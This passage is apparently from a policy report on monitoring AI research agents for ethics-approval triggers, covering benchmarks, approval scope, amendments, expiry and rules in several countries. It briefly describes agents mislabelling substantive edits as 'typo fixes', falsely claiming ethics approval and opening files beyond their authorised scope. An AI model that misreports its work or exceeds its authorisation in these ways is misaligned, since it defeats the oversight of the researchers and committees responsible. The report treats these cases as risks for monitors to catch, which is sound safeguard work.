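Using a larger model would probably help little, since the large models averaged only 1.7 points more than the small ones. Switching on extended reasoning made no significant difference in seven of nine comparisons.

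In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) varied the wording of requests while keeping the underlying problem the same. They wrote 270 scenarios in ten areas of research ethics, each in five versions. Four versions ask for help with misconduct that ranges from obvious to barely visible, and the fifth is a legitimate request. They sent all 1,350 prompts to 16 models. Two language models judged the replies, and three people checked a sample of 1,000, with high agreement.

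On average, the models refused 79 per cent of the most obvious requests but only 28 per cent of the least obvious. Newer models generally refused more often, though the gap remained. The models were stricter about human and animal subjects than about fabrication or plagiarism, which is mildly encouraging for approval triggers.

People who start unapproved research by mistake rarely describe it that way. They write that they want "some feedback from users" or "a quick look at last year's records". Tests of a monitor should therefore use plans written in ordinary working language, because testing only blatant cases would overstate how well the monitor works.

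SciIntBench's main limitation for this purpose is that it counts a reply to a misconduct request as either help or refusal. When a task involves an approval trigger, the best response is often to keep drafting the questionnaire but not send it until somebody has determined whether the study needs approval. Whether a model writes the questionnaire therefore doesn't reliably show whether it recognised the trigger.

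Hosseini and colleagues worry that an AI reviewer might favour other automated systems. The study by Meguimtsop and colleagues offers some reassurance. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, and they agreed on 96 per cent of replies. The refusal rates the two judges measured differed by less than one percentage point, both for OpenAI's models and for Anthropic's. However, spotting a refusal is much easier than deciding whether a project counts as research, so this agreement may not carry over to that task.

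### Studies of automated ethics review

Other researchers have tested whether language models can do parts of a committee's work. In the pilot by Fukataki and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly extracted a study's design, risks and benefits in all ten trials. It extracted the objectives and background fully in eight trials and partially in two, while the older GPT-4 extracted them fully in only three.

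A monitor most needs the objectives, because they show whether the work is research. One person checked the pilot's outputs against the documents, and the team did not compare them with a committee's conclusions. The pilot therefore tested whether a model can find information in a protocol, but not whether it can judge the protocol.

An earlier study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, which Hosseini and colleagues summarise, came closer to testing judgement by giving ten IRB cases to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. The chatbots recognised vulnerable groups and conflicts of interest, and suggested corrections. None consistently dealt with the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid IRB decision), and their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent. The study did not evaluate the quality of the answers, so it gives no accuracy figure.

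The tools on the market may be worse than the best research prototypes. Hosseini and colleagues also cite a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues of 42 custom chatbots for IRB work. Only four had training specific to the purpose, one of them on a single consent form. A chatbot that can't explain what an IRB reviews is unlikely to detect when a project needs IRB review, and only five of the 42 could describe an IRB's role, the kinds of research it reviews and the standard requirements for consent.

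EthicAlly, the prototype Grohmann built for the social sciences and humanities, gives a better idea of what is possible. A researcher enters her field, country and proposal on a web page. The software sends them to Claude Sonnet 4 with detailed instructions and returns a report within about a minute. The report covers principles such as informed consent and confidentiality, suggests changes and gives a risk score from 1 to 5.

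To test EthicAlly, Grohmann had ChatGPT write 25 fictional proposals, each containing a chosen ethical problem. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on his own ward about their recovery. The proposal included assurances that taking part was voluntary and would not affect anyone's care, but EthicAlly still flagged that patients may find it hard to refuse the doctor treating them. It recommended that an independent researcher recruit and interview them.

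The reports identified the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals. The exception was a plan to give homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann considered it an attempt to make them conform, but EthicAlly rated it as benign. Grohmann accepts that many human reviewers would have agreed with the software.

That is an impressive result for a simple system, but with only 25 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent. More importantly, every proposal contained a problem, so the test could not measure false alarms. The library's monitor would produce far more of these than misses.

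A risk score also doesn't establish whether a legal trigger applies. A harmless survey might score 1 and still need a determination, so an institution that used EthicAlly's score to decide what to escalate would miss low-risk studies that legally need review. A risky project might score 5 even though no rule requires it to go to a committee.

All of these tools start with a document that describes a study. A researcher preparing a submission already knows she may need ethics approval, but a monitor has to work that out from emails, code and purchase orders. Good results on finished proposals therefore don't show that a model would have flagged the library's experiment.

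Grohmann, like Hosseini and colleagues, insists that people must make the final decision, partly because it can depend on local facts. For example, a biosafety plan that suits one institution may be completely inappropriate at another with different facilities and a different tolerance for risk. Automatic detection is compatible with this argument, since a monitor can flag a case for people to decide.

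### Tests of answers and tests of actions

Most of this evidence concerns what models write when somebody asks them a question:

| Study | What the system had to do | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions about a scenario | Answers |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | Reply to one request | Answers |
| Fukataki and colleagues | Extract information from research documents | Answers |
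| Grohmann | Write a report on a proposal | Answers |
| Fuchs and colleagues | Analyse data on a scientific computing cluster | Actions, but without ethics triggers |

Tripathi and colleagues write that their benchmark evaluates a model on "what it does, not what it knows", but the models had no tools and gave each answer as a single character. This format is reasonable for comparing models, although the question itself signals that there is something to decide. An agent in the middle of a long task gets no such prompt. Meguimtsop and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't yet cover tool-using agents or problems that emerge over several steps.

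In Wen and Li's re-identification test, grading only the answers would have given full marks to some models whose searches had already found the person.

Scientists interviewed by Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models, want tests of what agents do. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports the interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 drew three suggestions from the interviews. A test of literature reviews could check whether the agent overlooks contradictory evidence or draws conclusions that its sources don't support. A coding test could check whether it opens files outside its authorised scope. A data-processing test could compare its methods and results with those of established human workflows.

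The file-access test is the most useful for approval triggers. If a committee has approved work on one dataset, opening another may require a new decision, and the log records whether the agent opened it. Ai2 presents these tests as proposals and wants scientists to help define the practices and safety requirements that a future benchmark would cover. It also says that much safety work on scientific AI has focused on catastrophic risks in areas like biology and nuclear physics, which leaves ordinary research conduct less well tested.

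Some of the necessary parts already exist. Tripathi and colleagues mention R-Judge, in which models judge the safety of completed agent logs, and ToolEmu, in which agents use simulated tools. A test of approval triggers could combine simulated tools with IntegrityBench's paired design. The agent would receive the library's task twice, once with a determination on file and once without, and a simulated email system would record whether the agent sent the 400 reminders each time.

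## Checking that an existing approval covers the next action

An agent that sends 400 reminders as part of an experiment may be doing nothing wrong, because a committee may already have approved the experiment. When a monitor finds that a trigger applies, it must check whether the action falls within the approval's scope, meaning the limits the committee set for the work. The action is a violation only if no current approval or exemption determination covers it.

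The limits usually concern procedures, population, sample size, site, personnel and dates, and an action has to respect all of them:

covered = within limit₁ AND within limit₂ AND … AND within limitₙ.

A single missing element is enough to show that a rule doesn't apply to an action, but an approval covers an action only if the action stays within every limit. For example, if an agent uses the approved questionnaire and sample size but recruits 17-year-olds for a study of adults, the approval doesn't cover those participants.

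If a protocol names the language model that will interview participants, the committee should probably see any change to a newer version before it is made, because the change affects what participants talk to. Limits like this are easy to overlook when software does the work, since replacing a model with a newer version looks like routine maintenance.

### Changes to research on people

Section 46.108(a)(3)(iii) of the Common Rule requires an IRB to have procedures to ensure that investigators follow the terms of its approval until the IRB has approved any proposed change. The wording is the same in HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) and the codified version, GPO's *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020), and nearly identical in the eCFR text of the Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule.

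The Common Rule has no exception for small changes. One experienced reviewer can approve a minor change under the expedited procedure, but the investigator must wait for that approval before making the change. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) counts revisions to the protocol, the consent document and other study documents as changes. Even changes that help participants need approval first. In a letter about clinical trials, HHS applied the requirement for prior approval to consent forms that needed new information about risks.

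The only exception is for changes necessary to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants. Suppose people in an online study report that a flickering image gives them severe headaches. An agent that removes the image at once is probably within the exception. Adding a new task in its place is harder to defend, because removing the image already ended the hazard.

Investigators have to explain such a change afterwards. According to UW–Madison's *Changes to Eliminate an Apparent Immediate Hazard to Subjects*, the university may treat the change as noncompliance if the IRB decides it wasn't necessary. A monitor should therefore let through any call that only pauses a study or closes recruitment, but hold any call that would add something to the study.

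Exemptions also have a scope. Kutztown University's *IRB Reporting and Continuing Review* requires investigators to report changes to exempt studies as well as approved ones. Reviewers under Queen's Health Systems' *SOP 405* (2024) check whether an amendment alters the original exemption.

### Changes to animal and biosafety work

The Animal Welfare Act regulations require an IACUC to review only "significant" changes, according to eCFR's *§ 2.31 Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, but they don't define the word. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014), with which the Agriculture Department's inspection service agrees, sorts changes by who must deal with them:

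| Change | Who must deal with it |
|---|---|
| Species, study objectives or principal investigator; greater pain or invasiveness; survival instead of nonsurvival surgery; a location outside the IACUC's programme; anything that affects staff safety | The full IACUC, or a member designated to review it |
| Anaesthetic, painkiller or test substance; euthanasia by another accepted method; duration, frequency, type or number of procedures | Administrative staff with a veterinarian, under a policy the IACUC has approved |
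| More animals | Administrative staff, under a policy the IACUC has approved |
| Spelling, grammar, contact details; staff other than the principal investigator | Administrative staff, who must check that new staff have the right training |
| Fewer animals | Nobody |

The second and third rows apply only where the IACUC has approved a suitable policy. A monitor therefore needs the institution's policies as well as the protocol before it can send a change to the right person.

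Most of these changes appear in an order or a cage command, but a change of objective may not. An agent that revises its hypothesis after each round of results could end up investigating a different question with the same mice, doses and schedule. Only its plan would show the difference, so the monitor should compare each new plan with the objective in the approved protocol.

The IACUC can suspend work that departs from the description it approved. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, an institution may also have to report significant unapproved changes to OLAW.

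For genetic engineering, NIH's current Guidelines prohibit principal investigators from starting or modifying research that requires prior IBC approval until they have it. The text, reproduced in University of South Carolina's *Principal Investigator Responsibilities*, lists class III-E along with the stricter classes. This is hard to reconcile with the separate rule that III-E work may begin once the investigator has registered it. Until NIH resolves this, an agent should ask the biosafety office before modifying III-E work.

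NIH doesn't currently permit one member to approve research on behalf of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), so even a small amendment to work under Section III-D of the NIH Guidelines seems to need the committee. A draft policy that would replace the Guidelines would require prior approval for any change that could affect the original biosafety assessment, but would allow minor amendments to go to one member or a small group. Harvard Medical School still lists the policy as a draft.

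### Three edits to a study of 300 adults

Suppose an IRB has approved a federally funded online study of sleep, in which 300 adults each answer one questionnaire. Halfway through, the agent finds that the answers vary more than expected. It sends the recruitment platform a single update that raises the sample to 400, adds a question about illegal drug use and corrects "recieve" to "receive".

| Edit | What it needs | What the tool call shows |
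|---|---|---|
| 300 people become 400 | IRB approval before the 301st person takes part; one reviewer may be enough | A number of places above the approved maximum |
| A question on drug use | IRB approval before anyone sees it, possibly from the full committee | An item that is missing from the approved questionnaire |
| A spelling correction | Strictly, IRB approval, unless the IRB has agreed to such corrections in advance | A one-word difference from the approved text |

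The IRB has already approved 300 participants, so the agent can continue the study with the original questionnaire up to that number while a reviewer considers the other 100. The monitor should count participants across all listings, because two listings of 200 people each would together exceed the limit.

The drug question needs the most thought, because a leaked answer could get someone prosecuted or fired. The IRB has to decide whether the change is still minor enough for one reviewer to handle. It may also want a new consent form, because people who agreed to answer questions about sleep might not expect one about drugs.

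If the sleep study had been exempt as a survey, the new question could end the exemption. The study could no longer rely on the condition that disclosure would not harm people, so it would have to meet one of the exemption's other two conditions.

Requiring approval for a spelling correction seems excessive, and the federal guidance on animal protocols leaves such corrections to administrative staff. An IRB could do something similar by approving a protocol that allows corrections that don't change a question's meaning. But a monitor can't use the size of an edit to determine whether the meaning changed. Changing one letter turns "Do you now smoke?" into "Do you not smoke?", which reverses the answers.

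The agent might describe the whole update as "typo fixes and minor improvements". The monitor should ignore that description and compare the new text with the approved version. It should also make the agent submit the three edits separately, so that the spelling correction doesn't have to wait for a decision about drugs.

### An approval record that software can read

To make these comparisons, a monitor needs the approval's limits as data. There seems to be no common standard for such a record, but one for the sleep study could look like this:

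| Field | Entry | What the monitor compares with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | IRB approval, with study number | Whether the action needs approval or only an exemption determination |
| Status and dates | Active; next check on March 2, 2027 | The time of the action |
| Responsible person and staff | The investigator and two assistants | The name on the agent's run |
| Population | Adults | The platform's eligibility settings |
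| Sample size | 300 people who start the questionnaire | The running total |
| Procedures | One questionnaire, no follow-up | The type of call and the plan |
| Materials | Digital fingerprints of the questionnaire and consent form | The text the agent is about to publish |
| Site | One account on one recruitment platform | The call's destination |
| Conditions and amendments | None yet | Anything else the IRB has required |

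A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes it. Comparing fingerprints shows whether the questionnaire has changed but not how, so the record also needs a link to the approved text. The sample-size entry has to specify whether it counts everyone who starts the questionnaire or only those who finish. If 40 people give up partway, 340 will have started by the time 300 have finished.

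The committee's office should issue the record. HHS's text already requires an IRB to notify the investigator and the institution of its decisions in writing, and the eCFR text requires the same of an IACUC. The office would therefore be putting an existing decision into a fixed format. If the agent extracted the limits from a letter instead, it might misread one, and the monitor would enforce the wrong limit.

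Before each regulated step, the monitor should look up the study number in the office's own system. A digital signature can prove that the office issued a record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the approval is still in force, because the committee may have suspended the study since. If the office's system is unavailable, the monitor should hold the action.

An approval held by another organisation, such as a contract laboratory, is harder to check. For genetic engineering, the laboratory's public website may help, because NIH's *4.1.27 Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires institutions to post the minutes of all institutional biosafety committee meetings since June 1, 2025. A recent decision may not appear yet, because the committee has to approve the minutes first, and redactions may hide the relevant details. A missing entry is a reason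 to call the biosafety office, but it doesn't prove that the laboratory lacks approval.

An agent's statement that approval exists is not evidence of approval. A language model can write "approved by the ethics committee" because study descriptions usually contain such a sentence, as in the AI Village draft that claimed there was an ethics review board. An agent may also mistakenly cite a real approval that was for last year's questionnaire. A tool therefore has to look up what an approval number covers, not just require one.

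Regulators already apply this principle to people. The Common Rule requires IRBs to decide which projects need verification "from sources other than the investigators" that nobody has made material changes. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for a platform where AI agents would publish research. Whoever registers an agent would have to provide a signed statement about the model's origins, and an independent person would also have to vouch for the record if the model is proprietary. Dogah concedes that the registrant and the independent person could collude. An ethics office is a better source for confirming an approval because it made the decision and doesn't depend on the study going ahead.

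Restricting an agent to approved tools, as Explore Science did, wouldn't catch the drug question, because the agent would add it through the approved platform.

### When nobody answers, or an approval runs out

A person may not respond when a monitor escalates an action. On Dogah's proposed platform, an agent would send a proposal to its affiliated researcher before starting a research project, and the researcher would have 48 hours to approve, revise or decline it. Institutions could set this limit anywhere from six hours to 14 days. If the researcher did not respond in time, the platform would archive the proposal and the agent would not proceed.

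Nobody has tested this part of the platform, and Dogah leaves its resistance to manipulation for later work. The person who approves the proposal is also a researcher, who cannot grant ethics approval on a committee's behalf. But the default is right for IRBs and IACUCs, which have to give their decisions in writing, so an unanswered email to either is not an approval.

Archiving requests after 48 hours suits ethics requests less well. If a committee meets once a month, the window would close many times before anyone could decide, and the agent might submit the same request again each time. Keeping the request open, blocking the action and sending reminders would work better.

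Under some rules, silence can count as permission, for example if nobody objects within 45 days of a European class 2 notification. The monitor therefore needs an entry for each rule stating what happens if nobody replies, and it should treat silence as a refusal if that entry is blank.

Approvals can also run out while a study is under way. The rules differ on how long one lasts:

- Under the Common Rule, an IRB must review research that needed the full committee at least once a year. Unless the IRB decides otherwise, studies eligible for expedited review need no such continuing review, and neither do studies that have only data analysis left.
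- Under the Animal Welfare Act regulations, an IACUC must carry out a complete review at least every three years.
- Under NIH's draft biosafety policy, approval would last at most three years, after which the investigator would need a new registration and review.

A blank expiry date is therefore normal for many online surveys, and a monitor that treated it as "expired" would stop approved work. Instead of leaving the field blank, the office should enter "no expiry" and a date for confirming that the study is still active.

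Expiry is hard to monitor because a violation may occur without any new action by the agent. For example, if the agent publishes a study in May, the approval ends on June 30, and the listing is still open on July 1, people can keep answering the questionnaire without any new tool call. The monitor should set the listing to close when the approval ends, and should set scheduled doses and laboratory runs to stop then too. Under the draft biosafety policy, an institution would have about 24 hours to notify NIH and 30 days to send a full report if research continued after its IBC approval had lapsed.

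### The cost of waiting

Neither the Common Rule nor the Animal Welfare Act regulations set a deadline for a committee to respond, so the wait depends on the institution. The 90-day limits for higher-risk European work with modified micro-organisms and for the planned US review of potential DGOF research are meant for new projects. A minor amendment to a survey should take much less time.

For an agent, the number of amendments may matter more than the length of each wait. If a project has n rounds of data collection that take t days each, and m amendments that take d days each, its total length is

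nt + md.

Suppose an agent runs ten one-day rounds and changes the questionnaire after each of the first nine. If the IRB takes a week to review each change, the project lasts 10 + 9 × 7 = 73 days. With two-day reviews, it would last 28. If the IRB had approved a range of questionnaires at the start, the rounds would take only ten days, although the first review would probably take longer.

The range has to be narrow enough for the committee to judge and for software to check. Approving "any question that improves the study" would leave the decision to the agent. For the sleep study, the IRB could approve a bank of 60 questions about sleep and let the agent choose up to 20 for each round. The monitor could then check every new version against the bank in seconds. The drug question would still have to wait for a reviewer, but the agent could collect the rest of the 300 approved responses in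 the meantime.

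## Which jurisdiction's rules apply

One committee's approval may not be enough if some participants live in another country, where a different committee has authority. The rules that apply depend on facts about the people and organisations involved in a study, and few of those facts appear in an agent's tool calls.

### Six facts that bring a rule into force

| Fact | What it can bring into force | Where a monitor could find it |
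|---|---|---|
| Funder | The Common Rule, even for work abroad | Grant and contract files |
| Institution | Its own policy, or a national code it has agreed to follow | The institution's policies |
| Researcher's place, employer and profession | National law, an employer's rules, a profession's code | Personnel records |
| Place of the participants or laboratory | State and national law on human research, as well as local animal, contained-use and export rules | Sometimes the tool call: a country filter or delivery address |
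| Product regulator | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules | The company's plans for the product |
| Publisher | A journal's or conference's conditions | The agent's plan, once somebody has chosen where to submit |

Each of these facts can make a different rule apply, even if the others don't hold, whereas a single trigger requires all of its elements. Several rules can apply to the same study.

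*Considerations for the Use of Human Participants in Vector Biology Research*, a guide for scientists who study mosquitoes and other disease carriers, explains that the Common Rule covers research supported by the US federal government even when it takes place in another country. Research without US government money or resources falls outside the rule, unless government employees or people acting for the government help conduct it. An agent that recruits villagers in Kenya could therefore need an American IRB's approval because of a federal grant, even if its recruitment messages never mention the grant.

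An employer's rules can depend on details such as whether the work is done during working hours. Birmingham VA Health Care System's *Human Research Protections Program*, from a US hospital system for military veterans, defines VA research as work by VA investigators "while on VA time", including investigators with unpaid appointments. Anyone who wants to enrol the hospital's patients or staff, or use its personnel, facilities or medical records, needs prior approval from its research committee. An agent has no working hours, so it is more sensible to check on whose behalf it is running and whose records it has opened.

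Asking the user won't always produce the right answer. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* reports interviews with 11 startups that look for signs of illness in people's voices. Two had sought no ethics review of their own. The founder of one didn't know what the IRB process was, and the other company reasoned that its team members at universities did not need that information. A third described itself as "purely private" with no connection to any public institution, yet a national research ethics committee had approved its clinical study.

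The study covered only 11 companies, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. But it suggests that when an institution's research office sets up a project, it should enter the funder, employer and product plans where the monitor can read them. A user's statement that "we're private, so no rules apply" should prompt a question.

### The gap in US law

Federal law requires IRB review of research on people mainly when a federal department conducts or supports the research, or when the study collects data for a product that the FDA or EPA regulates. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* explains that federal law does not require review of a study outside a university that has no federal funding and no connection to such a product. Most universities apply the federal rules to all human studies on campus, whoever pays for them.

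*Unregulated Health Research Using Mobile Devices* (2021) lists people in this gap, including independent researchers, citizen scientists, patients who organise their own studies, and people who experiment on themselves. Research agents will probably increase their number, because people who could never have designed and run a trial alone can now ask software to do it.

Whether the FDA's human-research rules apply depends on what a company intends to do with the data. Suppose a company's agent tests whether a meditation app reduces anxiety. If the company only wants to improve the app, the rules may not apply. If it wants the results to support an application to sell the app as a medical device for anxiety disorders, they probably do, even if the participants and questionnaires are the same.

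A federally funded study of a medical product may have to follow both sets of rules, and an exemption from one does not exempt it from the other. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress told HHS to harmonise the two sets as far as possible. The FDA proposed a rule to do this in September 2022 but has not finalised it.

Some state laws apply more broadly than the federal rules. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who conducts research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds the work, and its attorney general can ask a court to stop research that doesn't comply. Because the law adopts the federal regulations, it seems to adopt their exemptions too. Virginia and New York have their own statutes, which require committee review of some research that the federal rules don't cover.

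A tool call that recruits "adults in the United States" doesn't mention Maryland, but about 1.8 per cent of Americans live there. In a random national sample of 100 people, the chance of including at least one Marylander is

1 − 0.982^100 ≈ 84 per cent.

A company that wants to rely on the gap in federal law must therefore exclude Maryland in its recruitment settings or accept that Maryland's law probably applies to part of the study.

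### Checking the box

An institution that does federally supported research on people promises in writing to follow the Common Rule. For HHS, this promise is the Federalwide Assurance, which covers the whole institution and lasts five years. Until recently, its form included an optional box for American institutions. *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance* (Kelly, 2024) explains that an institution that ticked it chose to apply the Common Rule to all its non-exempt human research, regardless of funding, except research covered by a separate assurance from another federal agency.

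According to a filing by OHRP, the HHS office that enforces the rule, ticking the box allowed OHRP to investigate research that HHS had neither conducted nor funded. An institution could extend only the Common Rule to such research, or also the additional HHS protections for pregnant women, prisoners and children.

When OHRP revised the Common Rule, it announced that it planned to remove the box, and the new form omits it. OHRP's *Assurance Process Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* dates the update to March 2026 and describes it as a way to reduce burden and clarify which research the regulations cover. CITI Program calls the removal of the box one of the most notable changes.

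Institutions can still apply the Common Rule to all their research as internal policy, as OHRP acknowledges in its filing. A privately funded survey at such a university therefore needs the same review. A researcher who skips it violates her employer's policy, but OHRP no longer gains authority over the study through the form.

A monitor must now get this fact from the university's current policy, since the new form doesn't record it. An agent searching the web could easily mistake an earlier version of OHRP's description of the process for the current one. The earlier version says that domestic institutions may voluntarily extend their assurance to all human research.

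Accreditation can create another duty. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) assesses organisations that review or conduct research. In *Use of the Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation*, AAHRPP does not require an organisation to meet regulations that don't bind it, but expects it to describe and provide equivalent protections where applicable. A private company that wants to keep its accreditation may therefore have to review studies that no law covers.

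### NACHRP and the next Common Rule

Researchers who wanted advice on such cases used to look to SACHRP, the committee that advised the health secretary on human research. The government terminated it on March 31, 2025, according to PRIM&R's *SACHRP Committee*. PRIM&R, a membership organisation for people who work in research ethics, now archives the committee's recommendations.

The successor committee, NACHRP, appears to work outside the government. According to PRIM&R's *Federal Public Policy Briefings*, NACHRP submitted a joint comment with PRIM&R and AAHRPP on the White House budget office's proposed new rules for federal grants. Two NACHRP representatives also took part in a briefing on that proposal, possible changes to the Common Rule, and NIH's plans for genomic data. These topics mostly concern research that the government funds or regulates, and PRIM&R's summary mentions no NACHRP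 proposal for research outside the federal rules.

A recommendation from NACHRP on that subject would be useful even without legal force, because companies that run experiments with agents have no agreed standard for deciding which experiments should get outside review. A private committee could write that standard without waiting for Congress.

HHS's published agenda shows no plan to close the gap. The *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says that the department is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would, for example, clarify terms, exempt more low-risk research, and allow more flexible review of trivial changes to a protocol. The last change might spare an agent from waiting for IRB approval of minor corrections. None of these examples would extend the rule to privately funded research.

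### Britain, Germany and Sweden

Britain also has no general law requiring an ethics committee to review every study of people. The law requires ethics review for trials of medicines and, in England and Wales, for intrusive research on adults who lack the capacity to consent. National policy requires it for research that recruits patients through the National Health Service. Universities require it for most other human research by their staff and students. None of these requirements usually applies to a private company's online survey of healthy adults.

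German law likewise requires review for trials of medicines and many studies of medical devices. Doctors have a broader duty under their professional code. They must get an ethics committee's advice before taking part in research that interferes with a person's physical or psychological integrity, or that uses data traceable to a person. A psychologist and a programmer could therefore run an experiment on sadness without consulting a committee, but might need to consult one if a doctor joined the team. The staff list would show a monitor whether the team includes a doctor.

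Sweden's Ethical Review Act bases its approval requirement on what happens to the participant, regardless of who funds the research. It requires approval for research that uses a method intended to affect people physically or psychologically, and for research that handles sensitive personal data such as health records or political opinions. A national authority makes the decision, and conducting such research without approval is a crime. The Act applies to research carried out in Sweden, so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers an experiment run entirely from abroad on people in Sweden.

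The University of Zurich said its committee's advice on the Reddit experiment had no legal force, and Swiss law helps explain why. Switzerland is outside the EU, and its Human Research Act covers research on disease and on the structure and function of the human body, which does not include a study of persuasion.

### Australia and Canada

Both countries rely mainly on national codes that bind institutions through their research funding. Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement applies to research under the authority of any institution eligible for money from the three federal research agencies, even if someone else funds the research. Drug trials need ethics approval by law. Some provinces add their own requirements, as Maryland does in the United States. Newfoundland and Labrador requires review of health research in the province, and Quebec's Civil Code requires a research ethics committee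 to approve and monitor research that could interfere with a person's integrity.

Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research similarly binds institutions that accept national research funding. A private company may have no legal duty to follow it unless, for example, the company tests an unapproved medicine. Explore Science nevertheless took its Prolific experiments to Bellberry, a committee that reviews studies for outside organisations.

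The Australian text has also defined research participants more broadly than the American one. *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?* examines an older edition of the National Statement, which listed six ways to become a participant. The last included being the source of information in an existing database, even if it was non-identifiable. The article argues against including non-identifiable data because it poses no risk to privacy. That argument looks weaker now that language models can identify the people in some anonymised interviews.

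A monitor's table of national rules should come from the legal texts, because published comparisons can contain mistakes. *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews*, which compares Australia, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, says that one American exemption applies when the research plan is publicly available. The rule requires the information or specimens to be publicly available. A monitor that copied this error could exempt a study of private medical records because its protocol was posted online.

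### China's ethics-review measures

Since 2023, China has issued two sets of rules that reach well beyond medicine. The first, from February 2023, applies to hospitals, universities and research institutes, and covers life-science and medical research involving people. Such research is defined to include using psychological methods to study human behaviour. Some work with public or anonymised data can be exempted, but an experiment that tries to change people's mood would be unlikely to qualify.

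The second, the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, took effect on December 1, 2023. They cover scientific activities that test, survey or observe people, or that use their personal information. They make companies, as well as universities and hospitals, responsible for ethics review. An organisation that works on life sciences, medicine or AI must set up its own committee if its research touches sensitive ethical areas, and one without a committee can commission another organisation's committee to do the review. Some work needs a second review by outside experts, including work on human–machine systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health. It is unclear how many chatbot experiments this covers.

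In August 2025, the industry ministry also published draft ethics measures specifically for AI, so a monitor's entry for China needs regular checking.

Separately from research ethics requirements, rules dating from 2004 bar foreign organisations, including companies, from conducting social surveys in China themselves. They must use a licensed Chinese agency, and the authorities must approve the survey. The definition of a social survey is broad and could well cover an online questionnaire about mood.

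### Data-protection duties

Data-protection law can apply where no ethics committee has authority. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart cover a company with no local office if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU or UK, or offers them goods or services. China's Personal Information Protection Law has a similar reach. An account number on a recruitment platform can be personal data, so omitting names doesn't necessarily take a study outside these laws.

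The company needs a legal basis for using the data and must tell people how it uses it. Under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, it must also assess the risks before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. If the assessment finds a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the regulator before processing the data. Chinese law requires an assessment before a company handles sensitive personal information.

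Whether data is sensitive depends on the questions asked. A rating of today's mood from 1 to 10 may not be health information, but answers to a depression questionnaire almost certainly are. An agent could start collecting sensitive data by switching to questions it considers more reliable.

The monitor should check separately for a risk assessment and a committee's ethics approval, because neither replaces the other.

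### One mood experiment in four places

Suppose a private company in Texas that sells a news app asks an agent to find out how the order of stories affects readers' mood. The agent designs an online experiment for a paper. Adults agree to take part, read either cheerful or gloomy stories for ten minutes, and rate their mood before and after. The agent plans to recruit 100 people in each of four places. The company has no federal money, university partner, medical staff or plans for a medical product.

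| Participants | Review required | By whom | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Common Rule review, unless the study is exempt | An IRB, which the company can hire, or whoever is authorised to determine exemption | The participants are in Maryland |
| England | Probably none by law | Nobody | The company recruits healthy adults without the health service or a university |
| Germany | Probably none by law | Nobody | No doctor takes part in the research |
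| China | Probably ethics review if a Chinese organisation takes part; less clear if none does | That organisation's committee, or one it commissions | Whether a Chinese organisation takes part |

In Maryland, the study may well qualify for the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, since it is short, uses adults who have agreed in advance, and is unlikely to upset anyone for long. It would not qualify if the company tested the stories secretly on its app's users.

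Facebook raised the same issue with a real experiment in January 2012. Without asking 689,003 users, it changed the emotional content of the posts they saw to find out whether their own posts would become happier or sadder. After the results appeared in 2014, James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, argued that the company had broken Maryland's law. No court appears to have decided whether that law binds an out-of-state company that reaches Marylanders only online, so the table gives the cautious answer.

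England and Germany still require the data-protection steps, and the risk assessment may be the only formal check before the experiment begins. For China, the agent should not publish the listing until the company has taken advice. The survey rules there may require a licensed agency, even if the ethics measures don't bind a company with no presence in the country.

One changed fact can alter several rows. If the company funded the study with an NIH grant, the Common Rule would cover all 400 participants, including those in England, Germany and China, and local requirements would also apply. If a German doctor joined to interpret the mood ratings, the German row would probably change, but the others might not.

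The agent's request to the recruitment platform would contain the number of places, the stories, the questions and perhaps four locations. If the agent filtered by state, the request would show the fact that decides whether Maryland's rules apply. It would not show whether the study involved a doctor, a grant or a Chinese partner. The agent should publish a separate listing for each of the four locations, so that uncertainty about China doesn't delay the work in England.

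### Publishing research that needed no review

Publishers ask about ethics review even when the law does not require it. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether they obtained IRB approval "or equivalent" for research with human subjects. Procedures differ between countries and institutions, so NeurIPS defers to local requirements. If no approval was required, authors can say so and explain why.

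Most scientific journals similarly ask authors to describe the ethical oversight or explain why none was needed, according to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*. But an editor may not accept the explanation, because investigators have the same conflict of interest whether or not the law requires a review.

The genetics company 23andMe met this problem in 2010, when it submitted a study of its customers to a journal without evidence of IRB review. According to *Consent and Internet-Enabled Human Genomics*, an account by the journal's editors, the company obtained a report from a commercial review firm after the first round of peer review. The firm had concluded that the work was "not human subjects research", partly because no investigator had interpersonal contact with a participant. The editors wrote that this seemed preposterous at first sight, but found that it followed common practice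 and a federal guidance statement.

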